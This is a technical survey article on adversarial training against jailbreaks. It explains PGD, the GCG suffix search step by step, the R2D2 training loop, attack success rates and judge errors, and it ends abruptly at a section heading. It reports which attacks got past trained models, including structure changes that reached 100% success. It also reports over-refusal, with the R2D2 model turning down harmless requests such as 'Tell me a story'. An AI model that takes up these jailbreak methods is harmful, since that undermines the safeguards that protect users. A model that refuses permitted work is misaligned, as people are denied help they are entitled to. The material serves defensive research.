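# Generating jailbreak prompts with adversarial training methods from image classifiers: attacks on language and image generators, and how far the robustness carries

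## Adversarial training for classifiers, and what changes with a generator

Adversarial training is a way to make a neural network harder to fool. It alternates between searching for inputs on which the network fails and training the network to handle them correctly. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers, networks that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. They have since applied it to generators: language models, which write text, and text-to-image models, which produce a picture from a written description.

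Developers train most public generators to refuse certain requests, and many add filters around them. A jailbreak prompt is an input that gets the prohibited output anyway. It is the counterpart of an image altered to fool a classifier, and some of the same search methods can find both. A developer who trains a generator on jailbreak prompts also wants it to withstand attacks that weren't used in training. Classifiers trained on altered images often failed to do this, and generators add further difficulties.

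### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that a barely perceptible change to an image can make a network misclassify it. They found these changes by maximising the network's prediction error. The same change could fool a second network trained on different data.

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a much faster method, the fast gradient sign method. It uses the gradient of the network's error with respect to the image to determine whether to raise or lower each pixel value to increase the error, then shifts every value by the same small amount in that direction. A shift of 0.007, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can record, changed the GoogLeNet classifier's label for a picture of a panda to "gibbon".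 The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the picture.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote attack and defence as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, treated as a list of numbers, and $y$ is its correct label. $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of these pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\theta$ is the network's weights. $\delta$ is the perturbation the attacker adds, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. In most of the experiments, $\mathcal{S}$ contained every $\delta$ that changes no pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets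 worse. The inner loop (the max) finds the permitted perturbation that gives the highest loss. The outer loop (the min) finds the weights that make this worst-case loss, averaged over images, as low as possible.

If the loss stays small for the worst $\delta$ in $\mathcal{S}$, then no $\delta$ in $\mathcal{S}$ fools the network, but a $\delta$ outside $\mathcal{S}$ still might.

For a deep network the exact maximum is out of reach, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats this step:

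$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the attacked input after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. The function $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each entry of the gradient, and $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest point in the allowed set around the original $x$.

Suppose a toy "image" has two numbers, $x=(0.50,\,0.30)$, and a classifier outputs "cat" whenever the score $2x_1-3x_2$ is above zero. The score here is 0.10, so the classifier correctly outputs "cat". Let $\varepsilon=0.05$, so the first number may range from 0.45 to 0.55 and the second from 0.25 to 0.35. PGD usually starts from a random point in that square, say $(0.51,\,0.32)$.

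1. With the standard logistic loss, the gradient at the starting point is about $(-0.97,\,+1.46)$. The loss rises if the first number falls and the second grows.
2. Only the signs count. With $\alpha=0.04$ the point moves to $(0.47,\,0.36)$.
3. The second number has left its range, so the projection pulls it back to 0.35.

At $(0.47,\,0.35)$ the score is $-0.11$ and the answer is "dog". One more step reaches the corner $(0.45,\,0.35)$, the worst point in the square, with a score of $-0.15$.

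The outer loop then takes one gradient step on the weights at that corner, with the label "cat" and a learning rate of 1. This changes the weights from $(2,\,-3)$ to about $(2.24,\,-2.81)$ and raises the corner's score to $+0.02$. That is still the lowest score in the square, so the classifier now labels every point in the square "cat".

Real networks offer no such certainty, because PGD might miss the worst point. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random places around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, which suggested that much worse points, if any existed, were hard to find with gradient methods. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs, their trained network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. They called this "still far from satisfactory". When they used the one-step fast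 gradient method in the inner loop instead, with large $\varepsilon$, the networks learned to handle that attack's narrow range of outputs but had no robustness to PGD.

### What is different about a generator

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary. The model converts each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers. It uses the embeddings to compute a probability for every possible next token, adds one of these tokens to the text, and repeats.

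PGD does not carry over directly to text. Shifting every pixel of an image slightly still gives a valid image, but a slightly shifted token embedding usually matches no token in the vocabulary, so nobody could type it. Attackers can instead search over token swaps, as GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) does with a string appended to the prompt. They can also run PGD on the embeddings. The resulting attack corresponds to no real text, so it is of little use against a public chatbot, but it may still be useful for training one.

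The loss is also harder to define for a generator. A classifier has one right label per image, but a chat model trained never to give out a pancake recipe has countless acceptable and unacceptable replies to a request for one. A gradient attack needs a specific target, so it usually maximises the probability of a fixed opening that signals compliance. This is only a proxy for the real goal, because the model may begin agreeably and then decline, or decline and then give the recipe anyway.

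The set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed perturbations also changes with a generator. For images, a small enough $\varepsilon$ ensures that a perturbed picture of a panda still shows a panda. Text has no such radius, because inserting "not" can reverse a request, while a complete rewrite or a translation can preserve its meaning. The attacker also has no reason to stay near the original wording. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024), a widely used benchmark of attacks and defences for language models, contrasts classifier attacks, which make bounded changes that preserve meaning, with jailbreak searches, which may use any input.

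This changes the aim of adversarial training. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim for a classifier as label invariance, which means giving the same answer before and after a small change to the input. For a language model, it describes the aim as output safety, which means producing no harmful content whatever the prompt. On that view, a prompt matters mainly as a trigger, whether or not it resembles an earlier prompt. Mazeika and colleagues likewise described adversarial training as restricting a generator's possible outputs but smoothing a classifier's responses.

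With a generator, the allowed set is every prompt anyone could write. No search can cover more than a tiny part of it, so the min-max objective no longer comes with a guarantee. A model can also satisfy the objective by refusing everything. Mądry and colleagues found a similar failure in classifiers, where small networks trained against PGD ended up giving every image the same label. The milder form in a generator is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, and a training method needs a second objective on ordinary prompts to limit it.

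The searches an attacker can run depend on their access to the model. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, defines a white-box attacker as one who has the model's parameters, gradients and architecture, and a black-box attacker as one who can only send inputs and observe outputs. GCG needs white-box access. PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a request in readable prose until another complies, needs only black-box access. A developer training a model has its weights, so the inner loop of adversarial training can use gradients even when outside attackers cannot.

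### The parts of an image generator

Most text-to-image systems that researchers attack are diffusion models, and two of their parts matter for attack and defence. The text encoder turns each token of the prompt into an embedding that also depends on the surrounding words. The denoiser starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of many steps, guided by these embeddings. In systems such as Stable Diffusion, a family of models with downloadable weights, the denoiser works on a compressed version of the image, and a decoder turns the result into pixels.

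The denoiser learns from real pictures. Training adds noise to a picture and penalises the denoiser for errors in predicting that noise:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert\, n-n_{\theta}(z_t,\,t,\,c)\,\big\rVert^{2}$$

Here $n$ is the added noise, $z_t$ is the noisy picture at noise level $t$, $c$ is the encoder's output for the caption, and $n_\theta$ is the denoiser's prediction.

An attacker can alter the tokens of a text-to-image model's prompt or, with white-box access, the embeddings. A defender can retrain the encoder, the denoiser or both. The model does not normally reply with a refusal, so its developer either places filters before and after it or fine-tunes it to stop generating a chosen kind of content. Researchers call this fine-tuning concept erasure.

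### Attack success rate, and why it travels badly

The usual measure of a jailbreak method is its attack success rate (ASR). Mazeika and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

In this formula, $y$ is a behaviour the model should refuse, such as giving the pancake recipe, rather than a label. The attack method $g$ produces $N$ prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$ for that behaviour, and $f_T(x_i)$ is the model's reply to $x_i$, cut off after $T$ tokens. The classifier $c$, which researchers call the judge, returns 1 if the reply exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. A clear attempt counts even when the content is wrong, so that a model is not rated safe just because it is incompetent. A recipe that would yield inedible pancakes is therefore still a success for the attacker.

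Mazeika and colleagues found that changing $T$ alone could move the ASR by up to 30% under the judges common in earlier work, which matched replies against lists of set phrases. Earlier papers used different values of $T$, so the team called comparing their results "effectively meaningless". HarmBench fixes $T$ at 512.

The number of tries affects the measured success rate even more. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines an earlier result in which an attack that varies a model's sampling settings scored 0.89 and GCG scored 0.31. The first score counted a behaviour as broken if the best of 392 replies succeeded, while GCG's score used only one reply. A prompt that works 1% of the time will work at least once in 392 tries with probability $1-0.99^{392}\approx 0.98$, so the two scores measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues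 then sent unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, 50 times each with highly random sampling. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 purpose-built jailbreaks in another study had reached 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

Judges make mistakes too, and the mistakes need not cancel. If an attack truly succeeds with probability $\alpha$, the expected ASR is

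$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Take two models with the same true rate, $\alpha=0.5$. If the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first, it reports 0.60. With 0.76 and 0.16 on the second, it reports 0.46. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, and one model looks distinctly safer than the other.

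HarmBench's classifier agreed with people on about 93% of its validation set. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested that classifier and three other automatic judges against 6,642 human labels on replies to jailbreak attempts, and found their accuracy close to chance on average. On Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time. The test was harder than usual because people labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to doubtful cases, but these are the cases that inflate an attack success rate. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest after correction for false alarms. The study included no adversarially trained models, so the judges' accuracy on those remains an open question.

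The scoring method can change which models appear most vulnerable. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) sent the same 250 prompts to each of seven open-weight models and scored the replies in two ways. Under a rule based on refusal phrases, Llama-3.1-8B was the most vulnerable, with an attack success rate of 40.8%. Under a language-model judge, Mistral-7B was the most vulnerable, at 62.0%, and Llama-3.1-8B was second from the bottom, at 18.4%. Much of the difference arose because the rule recognised refusals only if they used straight apostrophes. At least 49 of the 102 replies it counted as successes against Llama-3.1-8B were refusals with curly apostrophes. Niloy and Rahaman had not yet validated either scoring method against human labels, so the second ranking is provisional as well.

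A fall in ASR within one study, with the same judge and the same number of tries, is therefore better evidence than a gap between two studies. Even that comparison is reliable only if the judge errs equally often on the model before and after training. This may not hold, because adversarial training can change how a model words its replies.

### Two meanings of transfer

An attack transfers when a prompt found on one model also works on another, as the doctored images of Szegedy and colleagues did. Robustness transfer is a property of the trained model rather than the prompt. If training against GCG also lowers the success rate of PAIR, robustness has transferred from the first attack to the second. Mazeika and colleagues saw this with R2D2, their GCG-based training method. It improved robustness against every attack they tried, though by less for some attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR.

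A defence can look stronger against attacks made on another model than against attacks made on the defended model itself. Mądry and colleagues tested their CIFAR10 network with images made by 7-step PGD. It classified 86.0% of them correctly when the attack was run on an ordinary network of the same design, 64.2% when it was run on a separately trained robust copy, and 50.0% when it was run on the network itself. A defender who tests only with old prompts found on another model is running something like the first of these tests.

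Classifiers trained to resist one type of perturbation often remained vulnerable to another. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) found that training against strong elastic warping of images lowered accuracy under all four other kinds of attack tested. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proved that such trade-offs are unavoidable in a simple statistical model. In its experiments, networks trained on several types at once usually made 5 to 10% more errors than networks trained on each type alone.

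## Training a chat model on token-search prompts: GCG and R2D2

Testing whether language models share this weakness required an attack that works on text and is strong enough to train against. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented one, called GCG. Early in 2024, Mazeika and colleagues built GCG into the training loop of R2D2. GCG succeeded against the trained model on about 6% of behaviours, but attacks that rewrite a request in ordinary prose still worked on roughly half.

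### How GCG chooses its tokens

GCG adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, to the end of the user's request. The attacker controls only the suffix. The chat software wraps the request and suffix in its own template, and the model responds to the full text.

To attack the chat model that must never give out a pancake recipe, the attacker fixes a target opening, "Sure, here is a pancake recipe", and searches for the suffix that makes this opening most likely. Zou and colleagues found that a model that starts its reply by agreeing usually goes on to provide the content. The target repeats the request because a suffix that told the model to forget the recipe and tell a joke would also produce a reply starting with "Sure".

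The loss is the negative log-probability of the target opening:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-\log p(t\mid x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log p(t_i\mid x,\,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Here $x$ is the whole input, including the suffix, and $t_1,\dots,t_H$ are the tokens of the target opening. The loss falls as the opening becomes more likely, so the attacker tries to minimise it.

PGD's small shifts would not give real tokens, but GCG can still use a gradient. It represents each chosen token as a list with one entry per token in the vocabulary, with 1 for the chosen token and 0 for the rest. The model turns this list into an embedding by multiplication, which also works with fractions, so the loss has a gradient with respect to every entry. If $g_b$ is the gradient entry for token $b$, replacing token $a$ with token $b$ changes the loss by roughly $g_b-g_a$.

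A single backward pass therefore gives an estimate for every possible swap at every position. The estimates are poor, because a gradient describes small changes and a swap is a large one. GCG uses them only to draw up a shortlist, and lets the actual loss decide. With the settings of the original experiments, which used a suffix of 20 tokens, each step goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient for all 20 positions.
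2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative gradient entries. This gives 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Pick 512 of these swaps at random, each of which changes one token.
4. Run the model on all 512 versions, measure the loss of each, and keep the version with the lowest.

The search repeats this 500 times.

A toy case with invented numbers shows why the last step matters. Suppose the suffix has two words, the vocabulary is "oak", "tin", "fog" and "red", and the current suffix is "oak oak". The loss is 6.0, which means that the pancake opening has a probability of about 0.25%. At the first position the gradient entry is 0.2 for "oak" and −1.1 for "tin", so the predicted loss after that swap is $6.0-1.1-0.2=4.7$. The shortlist holds two swaps per position:

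| Swap | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| First word to "tin" | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| First word to "fog" | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| Second word to "fog" | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Second word to "red" | 5.5 | 5.9 |

The swap predicted to help most would have lowered the probability of the opening. GCG chooses "oak fog" instead, which raises that probability to about 1%.

GCG relies less on the gradient than PGD does and uses far more trial runs. It needs no projection step because every candidate is already a sequence of real tokens. It also has no $\varepsilon$, so the suffix can be any 20 tokens.

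Most of GCG's components existed before. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, also uses gradients to shortlist token swaps and then tests them, but it picks one position before each round of tests. GCG spreads the same number of tests over all positions. GCG made Llama-2-7B-Chat output the exact harmful sentence for 57% of target sentences, compared with 3% for AutoPrompt.

Zou and colleagues also searched for one suffix that would work on many requests. They add up the gradients and losses over the requests and choose the token swap that gives the lowest total loss. The search begins with a single request and adds the next one only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than starting with the full set. The sums can also include several models, as long as they divide text into the same tokens.

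### What the attack achieved in 2023

The main targets were Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, an open chat model trained on ChatGPT conversations. With a separate suffix for each of 100 harmful requests, GCG got Vicuna to comply with 99 and Llama with 56.

A single suffix optimised over 25 behaviours did at least as well as suffixes made for individual requests. It worked on all 25 for Vicuna and on 88% for Llama. On 100 other behaviours not used in the search, it worked on 98% for Vicuna and 84% for Llama. Llama was more vulnerable to the single suffix than to the individual ones. The tests of the two kinds of suffix used different numbers of behaviours, which may explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it.

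To test whether the attack transferred, the team optimised suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna and, in one run, also on two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They then added these suffixes to 388 new harmful requests and sent them to commercial models whose weights they did not have. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of the plain requests and 47.4% of those with the suffix from the four-model run. GPT-4's compliance rose from 8.0% to 34.5% with a suffix optimised on Vicuna alone. Compliance by Anthropic's Claude 2 rose only from 0% to 1.8%.

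When a behaviour counted as broken if any of several suffixes worked, the success rates rose to 86.6% for GPT-3.5 and 46.9% for GPT-4, while Claude 2 stayed at 2.1%. Google's PaLM-2 reached 66.0% on this count, but the team also sampled eight of its replies to every prompt and needed only one success. Zou and colleagues suspected that the suffixes worked so well on the GPT models because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. They also noticed that transfer improved during the first half of the search and then declined, as the suffix became too specialised to the models it came from. These results are all for models from 2023.

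When the suffixes failed to elicit a behaviour from GPT-3.5, one team member spent up to 30 seconds rewording the request itself, and got nearly all of these failed cases to work. Rewording also mattered when other researchers tested R2D2.

### Why training on GCG prompts looked too expensive

Adversarial training runs an attack at every weight update. This is practical for images, where even strong versions use fewer than ten gradient steps per update. A full GCG search takes 500 steps, each with 512 passes through the model to test candidates and one more for the gradient, or about 257,000 passes for one suffix. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) estimated that such an attack takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than one on an image classifier, and judged it infeasible to train on freshly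 optimised prompts.

To save compute, they instead tried a fixed set of harmful prompts that people had written by hand while probing other models. They mixed these into the training data of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, so that one example in five was a harmful prompt with a refusal as the correct reply. They then measured how often the model complied with harmful requests, with and without a GCG suffix.

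| Training | Complied with plain request | Complied with GCG suffix added |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions only | 95% | 96% |
| Harmful prompts mixed in from the start | 94% | 96% |
| Harmful prompts mixed in for 500 further steps after ordinary training | 89% | 95% |

The extra training did almost nothing against GCG. But unlike adversarial training for classifiers, it involved no attacks on the model during training and no prompts with optimised suffixes. Even the best version still complied with plain requests 89% of the time, so the model had hardly learned to refuse. The result is evidence that a modest amount of training on fixed, human-written prompts doesn't protect against GCG, but we can infer little from it about the effect of training on GCG prompts.

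Jain and colleagues also tried a harsher variant, which trained the model towards the refusal and lowered the probability of a harmful reply. The model then answered most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm". When the team cut the share of harmful prompts to 10% and then 5%, the model just repeated a single token.

Other defences looked better at the time. GCG suffixes are gibberish, and a filter that measured how improbable a prompt's wording was caught almost all of them, though it also flagged about 6% of harmless instructions. Having ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt first cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same rate as with no attack. Since a simple filter already stops GCG prompts, the case for R2D2 depends largely on whether training on them also protects against prompts that look like normal text.

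### The R2D2 training loop

R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) makes adversarial training with GCG computationally feasible by never running a GCG search to completion. It keeps a pool of partly optimised prompts and improves a few of them at a time while the model trains. Mazeika and colleagues took the idea from work that sped up adversarial training for image classifiers by reusing earlier attacks.

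They started from the base version of Mistral 7B, an open model that predicts text but has no chat training. The procedure was:

1. Set up a pool of 180 test cases. Each consists of a prompt that GCG can modify and a target opening that signals compliance.
2. Draw 8 test cases at random and run 5 GCG steps on each, against the model as it currently stands.
3. Compute the losses on these 8 prompts and on a batch of ordinary conversations, and update the weights once.
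4. After every 50 updates, reset a random 20% of the pool, which is 36 test cases, so that the search starts on them afresh and the prompts stay varied.
5. Stop after 500 updates.

With these settings, a test case would get about 55 GCG steps on average before a reset, compared with 500 in a full search. Those steps are also spread over many versions of the model, because training changes the weights before the search returns to the same test case.

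R2D2 takes much less computation than optimising every prompt from scratch. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, to produce one GCG prompt for a model of this size. R2D2 attacks 8 prompts at each of 500 updates, or 4,000 in all, and optimising each from scratch would have taken more than 1,300 processor-hours. The actual run, including training, took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 processor-hours. That is still a lot of computation by the standards of image classifiers. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) counted 2,565 forward passes for each prompt that R2D2 updates, compared with ten for their own attack on embeddings.

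The outer loop minimises the sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{-\log\big(1-f_\theta(t\mid x)\big)}_{\text{away}}+\underbrace{\big(-\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x)\big)}_{\text{toward}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

Here $f_\theta(t\mid x)$ is the model's probability of the target opening $t$ after the attacked prompt $x$, and $t_{\text{refusal}}$ is a fixed refusal sentence. GCG raises the probability of "Sure, here is a pancake recipe", and training on the away loss lowers it. Training on the toward loss raises the probability of the refusal. Suppose that for one attacked prompt the opening has a probability of 0.30 and the refusal 0.05. The away loss is then 0.36 and the toward loss 3.00. Once training has brought the probabilities to 0.01 and 0.90, the losses are 0.01 and 0.11, so they can't fall much further.

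The away loss in R2D2 can't fall below zero and is nearly flat by the time it gets close. The variant that wrecked the model of Jain and colleagues instead pushed down $\log f_\theta(t\mid x)$ itself, which has no lower bound. Each time the probability falls by a factor of ten, that loss improves by another 2.3, so training keeps lowering the probability long after the opening has stopped being a danger. This difference may help to explain why R2D2 stayed usable, though the two experiments differed in much else. However, Xhonneux and colleagues tried the same form of away loss as R2D2 in their own training method and could not find a model that was both robust and reasonably useful. They used the plain log-probability instead, with a cut-off to stop the loss from falling indefinitely.

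The remaining term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$, is the usual loss for training a chat model to imitate good replies. It is computed on UltraChat, a large set of ordinary conversations, and counters over-refusal.

### Results, attack by attack

On HarmBench, GCG succeeded against the R2D2 model for 5.9% of behaviours, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for the 13B version, previously the most robust models against GCG. (The benchmark's full results differ slightly, with 5.5% for R2D2.) In these tests, GCG ran directly on the trained model, with access to its weights. GCG's loss stayed high as the search went on, so the search was failing to make the target opening likely.

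The most similar model trained without R2D2 is Zephyr 7B, a chat model that other developers built from the same Mistral base. The table gives the ASR on both models over all 400 text behaviours.

| Attack | How it produces prompts | Zephyr 7B | With R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Token search, one suffix per behaviour | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| GCG-Multi | Token search, one suffix for several behaviours | 62.5% | 4.9% |
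| GCG-Transfer | GCG suffixes found on other models | 61.1% | 0.0% |
| AutoPrompt | Token search, one position per step | 60.5% | 5.5% |
| PEZ | Token search by way of embeddings | 62.5% | 2.9% |
| GBDA | Token search by way of probabilities over tokens | 62.8% | 0.2% |
| UAT | Token search by gradient estimate | 62.3% | 0.0% |
| Plain request | No attack | 65.8% | 14.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Fixed templates that people wrote | 66.0% | 13.6% |
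| AutoDAN | Genetic algorithm that varies handwritten templates | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| Zero-Shot | A language model writes prompts without feedback | 60.0% | 7.2% |
| Stochastic Few-Shot | A language model imitates the prompts that scored best | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| PAP | A language model adds persuasive arguments | 32.9% | 24.3% |
| PAIR | A language model rewrites the request after each failure | 58.8% | 48.0% |
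| TAP | Like PAIR, but follows several lines of rewriting at once | 66.5% | 60.8% |
| TAP-Transfer | TAP prompts found on another model | 69.3% | 54.3% |

The attack success rate (ASR) fell for every attack, and the average dropped from about 62% to 19%. Robustness transferred almost completely to the other token searches and quite well to handwritten templates, which look nothing like a GCG suffix. It transferred badly to PAIR and TAP, where the ASR fell by only 18% and 9% of its original value, respectively.

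The R2D2 model refused most readable prompts, but an attacker who could search among them found many exceptions. Zero-Shot prompts, which are readable, succeeded only 7.2% of the time. Stochastic Few-Shot starts with the same kind of prompts, then selects and imitates those that bring the target model closest to complying. This feedback raised the success rate to 43.5%. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may need several different attacks in the inner loop.

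Zephyr is also an easy baseline to improve on. Its developers trained it to be helpful but did not train it to avoid harmful outputs, and it complied with two thirds of the requests without any attack. Some of the improvement in every row must therefore come simply from teaching the model to refuse. A control model, trained to refuse the same requests without GCG suffixes, would show how much.

R2D2 compares less well with Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had trained against several rounds of attacks by human testers. PAIR and TAP each succeeded on 9.3% of behaviours against Llama 2, and the average success rate over the 16 attacks was about 8%, less than half the rate against R2D2. R2D2 was more robust than Llama 2 against GCG and its variants, but less robust against almost all the attacks written in prose.

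The R2D2 model's results varied by type of behaviour. Half of the behaviours in the table are short, self-contained requests. On these, the model complied with 1% of plain requests, GCG never succeeded, and PAIR succeeded 57.5% of the time. Another quarter attach a passage of text and ask for something based on it. The model complied with 48% of these requests when they were plain, but with only 21% when a GCG suffix was added. On Zephyr, a suffix slightly raised the rate for the same behaviours, from 86% to 90%. The drop on R2D2 suggests that the model had partly learned to treat the suffix itself as a reason to refuse.

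A later replication makes the results for PAIR less clear-cut. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) applied R2D2 training to three chat models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) before and after training.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|
| H2O-Danube3-500M | 62.9% → 20.0% | 72.9% → 10.0% | 37.1% → 34.3% |
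| StableLM-2-1.6B | 68.6% → 11.4% | 84.3% → 34.3% | 45.7% → 45.7% |
| H2O-Danube3-4B | 74.3% → 35.7% | 87.1% → 18.6% | 47.1% → 45.7% |

PAIR lost most of its success on all three, and on two of them R2D2 reduced PAIR's success more than that of GCG, the attack it trains on. So R2D2 doesn't always transfer weakly to PAIR, as it did on Mistral 7B. The difference may come from the model or from how strong a version of PAIR the testers ran. Crescendo's success hardly changed. It works toward its goal over several fairly innocent-looking turns of conversation, which are nothing like the single prompts with a suffix that R2D2 trains on.

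### The cost in usefulness, and a dependence on wording

Mazeika and colleagues checked the model's general ability with MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge scored out of 10. R2D2 scored 6.0, compared with 6.5 for the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B and 7.34 for Zephyr. Zephyr had an extra stage of training on human-style preferences that R2D2 left out, so the gap between those two doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. On these figures, making the model robust seemed to reduce its general ability only slightly.

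Xhonneux and colleagues found that the released model refused the request "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also refused harmful requests phrased as commands but answered them when they were phrased as polite questions. Most requests in HarmBench's training data are commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse that phrasing as well as the harmful content. To check this, the team wrote 40 harmless requests in the style of HarmBench's behaviours, and R2D2 refused many more of them than models trained with the team's own method did.

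The usual ability tests had hidden the model's excessive refusals. A chat model normally receives its input inside a template that marks which words come from the user. Safety tests keep this template, but common knowledge tests such as MMLU leave it out. The R2D2 model answered questions and looked capable without the template, and looked safe with it, partly because it refused so much. Users don't get both results at once, because the template stays the same whatever the topic. MT-Bench does use the template, but its questions have more varied phrasing, so the model could do fairly well there and still refuse to tell a story.

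This dependence on wording may also explain the PAIR results. An attack that rewrites a request will eventually turn a command into another grammatical form, which might be enough to get past R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues measured a PAIR success rate of 40% on R2D2 over HarmBench's first 40 test behaviours, close to the original 48.0%. They did not test how many of those successes came from the change of grammar alone.

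Attackers who know about such habits can exploit them. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion found that their standard attack had little effect on the released R2D2 model. They reasoned that the model had learned to refuse prompts with one particular structure, a request followed by an adversarial suffix. When they switched to a prompt with a different structure, their attack success rate reached 100%.

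## Robustness to moved, longer and costlier attacks: the scaling experiments

R2D2 failed against a prompt with an unfamiliar structure, but that result doesn't show how small a change is enough to defeat it. Later experiments varied one property of the attack at a time: how it searches for its string, where the string goes, how long the string is, and how much computation the attacker uses.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran many of these tests on models whose sizes span three orders of magnitude. The work came from the research non-profit FAR.AI and appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. The team adversarially trained only classifiers, not chatbots, which made the measurements cleaner but limits what we can infer from them about jailbreaks.

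### Models, tasks and three ways to find a string

Most of the results come from Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same text, so they differ mainly in size. Howe and colleagues replaced the part of each model that predicts the next token with one that chooses between two labels. This produced classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They also used Qwen2.5, a newer and more capable open family, and trained its models adversarially at sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

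The six classification tasks were to detect spam, tell positive film reviews from negative ones, pick the more helpful of two chatbot replies, pick the more harmless of two, check whether two passwords match, and compare the lengths of two words. An attack adds tokens to the text without changing the right answer. It succeeds if the classifier was correct before and is wrong afterwards, so scoring it doesn't require a judge. In a seventh, generative task, Qwen2.5 chat models had to refuse harmful requests. The team attacked these models but didn't train them.

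The simplest attack, RandomToken, appends ten random tokens and tries again with ten new ones until the classifier errs or the budget runs out. GCG also used ten tokens here, and optimised them separately for each text. The third attack, BEAST, comes from Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*. It needs no gradients. Where GCG starts with a full string and swaps tokens, BEAST builds its string from left to right:

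1. Sample several likely next tokens for the prompt from a language model. Each one starts a candidate string.
2. Sample several likely next tokens for each candidate, and make a longer string with each of them.
3. Measure the attack's loss on all the longer strings and keep the few with the lowest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the strings have the intended length.

On Vicuna-7B, Sadasivan and colleagues' BEAST attack reached a success rate of 89% in under a minute per prompt on one graphics processor, while a gradient-based attack needed more than an hour to reach 70%. They recognised refusals by matching set phrases, so both figures are probably too high. BEAST's strings also look less odd than GCG's, because every token is a plausible continuation of the text before it. When Howe and colleagues checked 21 attacked texts, BEAST had made the strangest passage more improbable in only two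 of them. A filter that catches GCG suffixes would therefore miss many BEAST strings unless it also flagged a lot of harmless text.

Before adversarial training, larger models were only sometimes harder to attack. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on the word-length task, size made no difference. On the generative task, the Qwen2.5 models' resistance to jailbreaks increased more steadily with size, but those models had already gone through safety training, which may explain the trend.

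### Training in rounds

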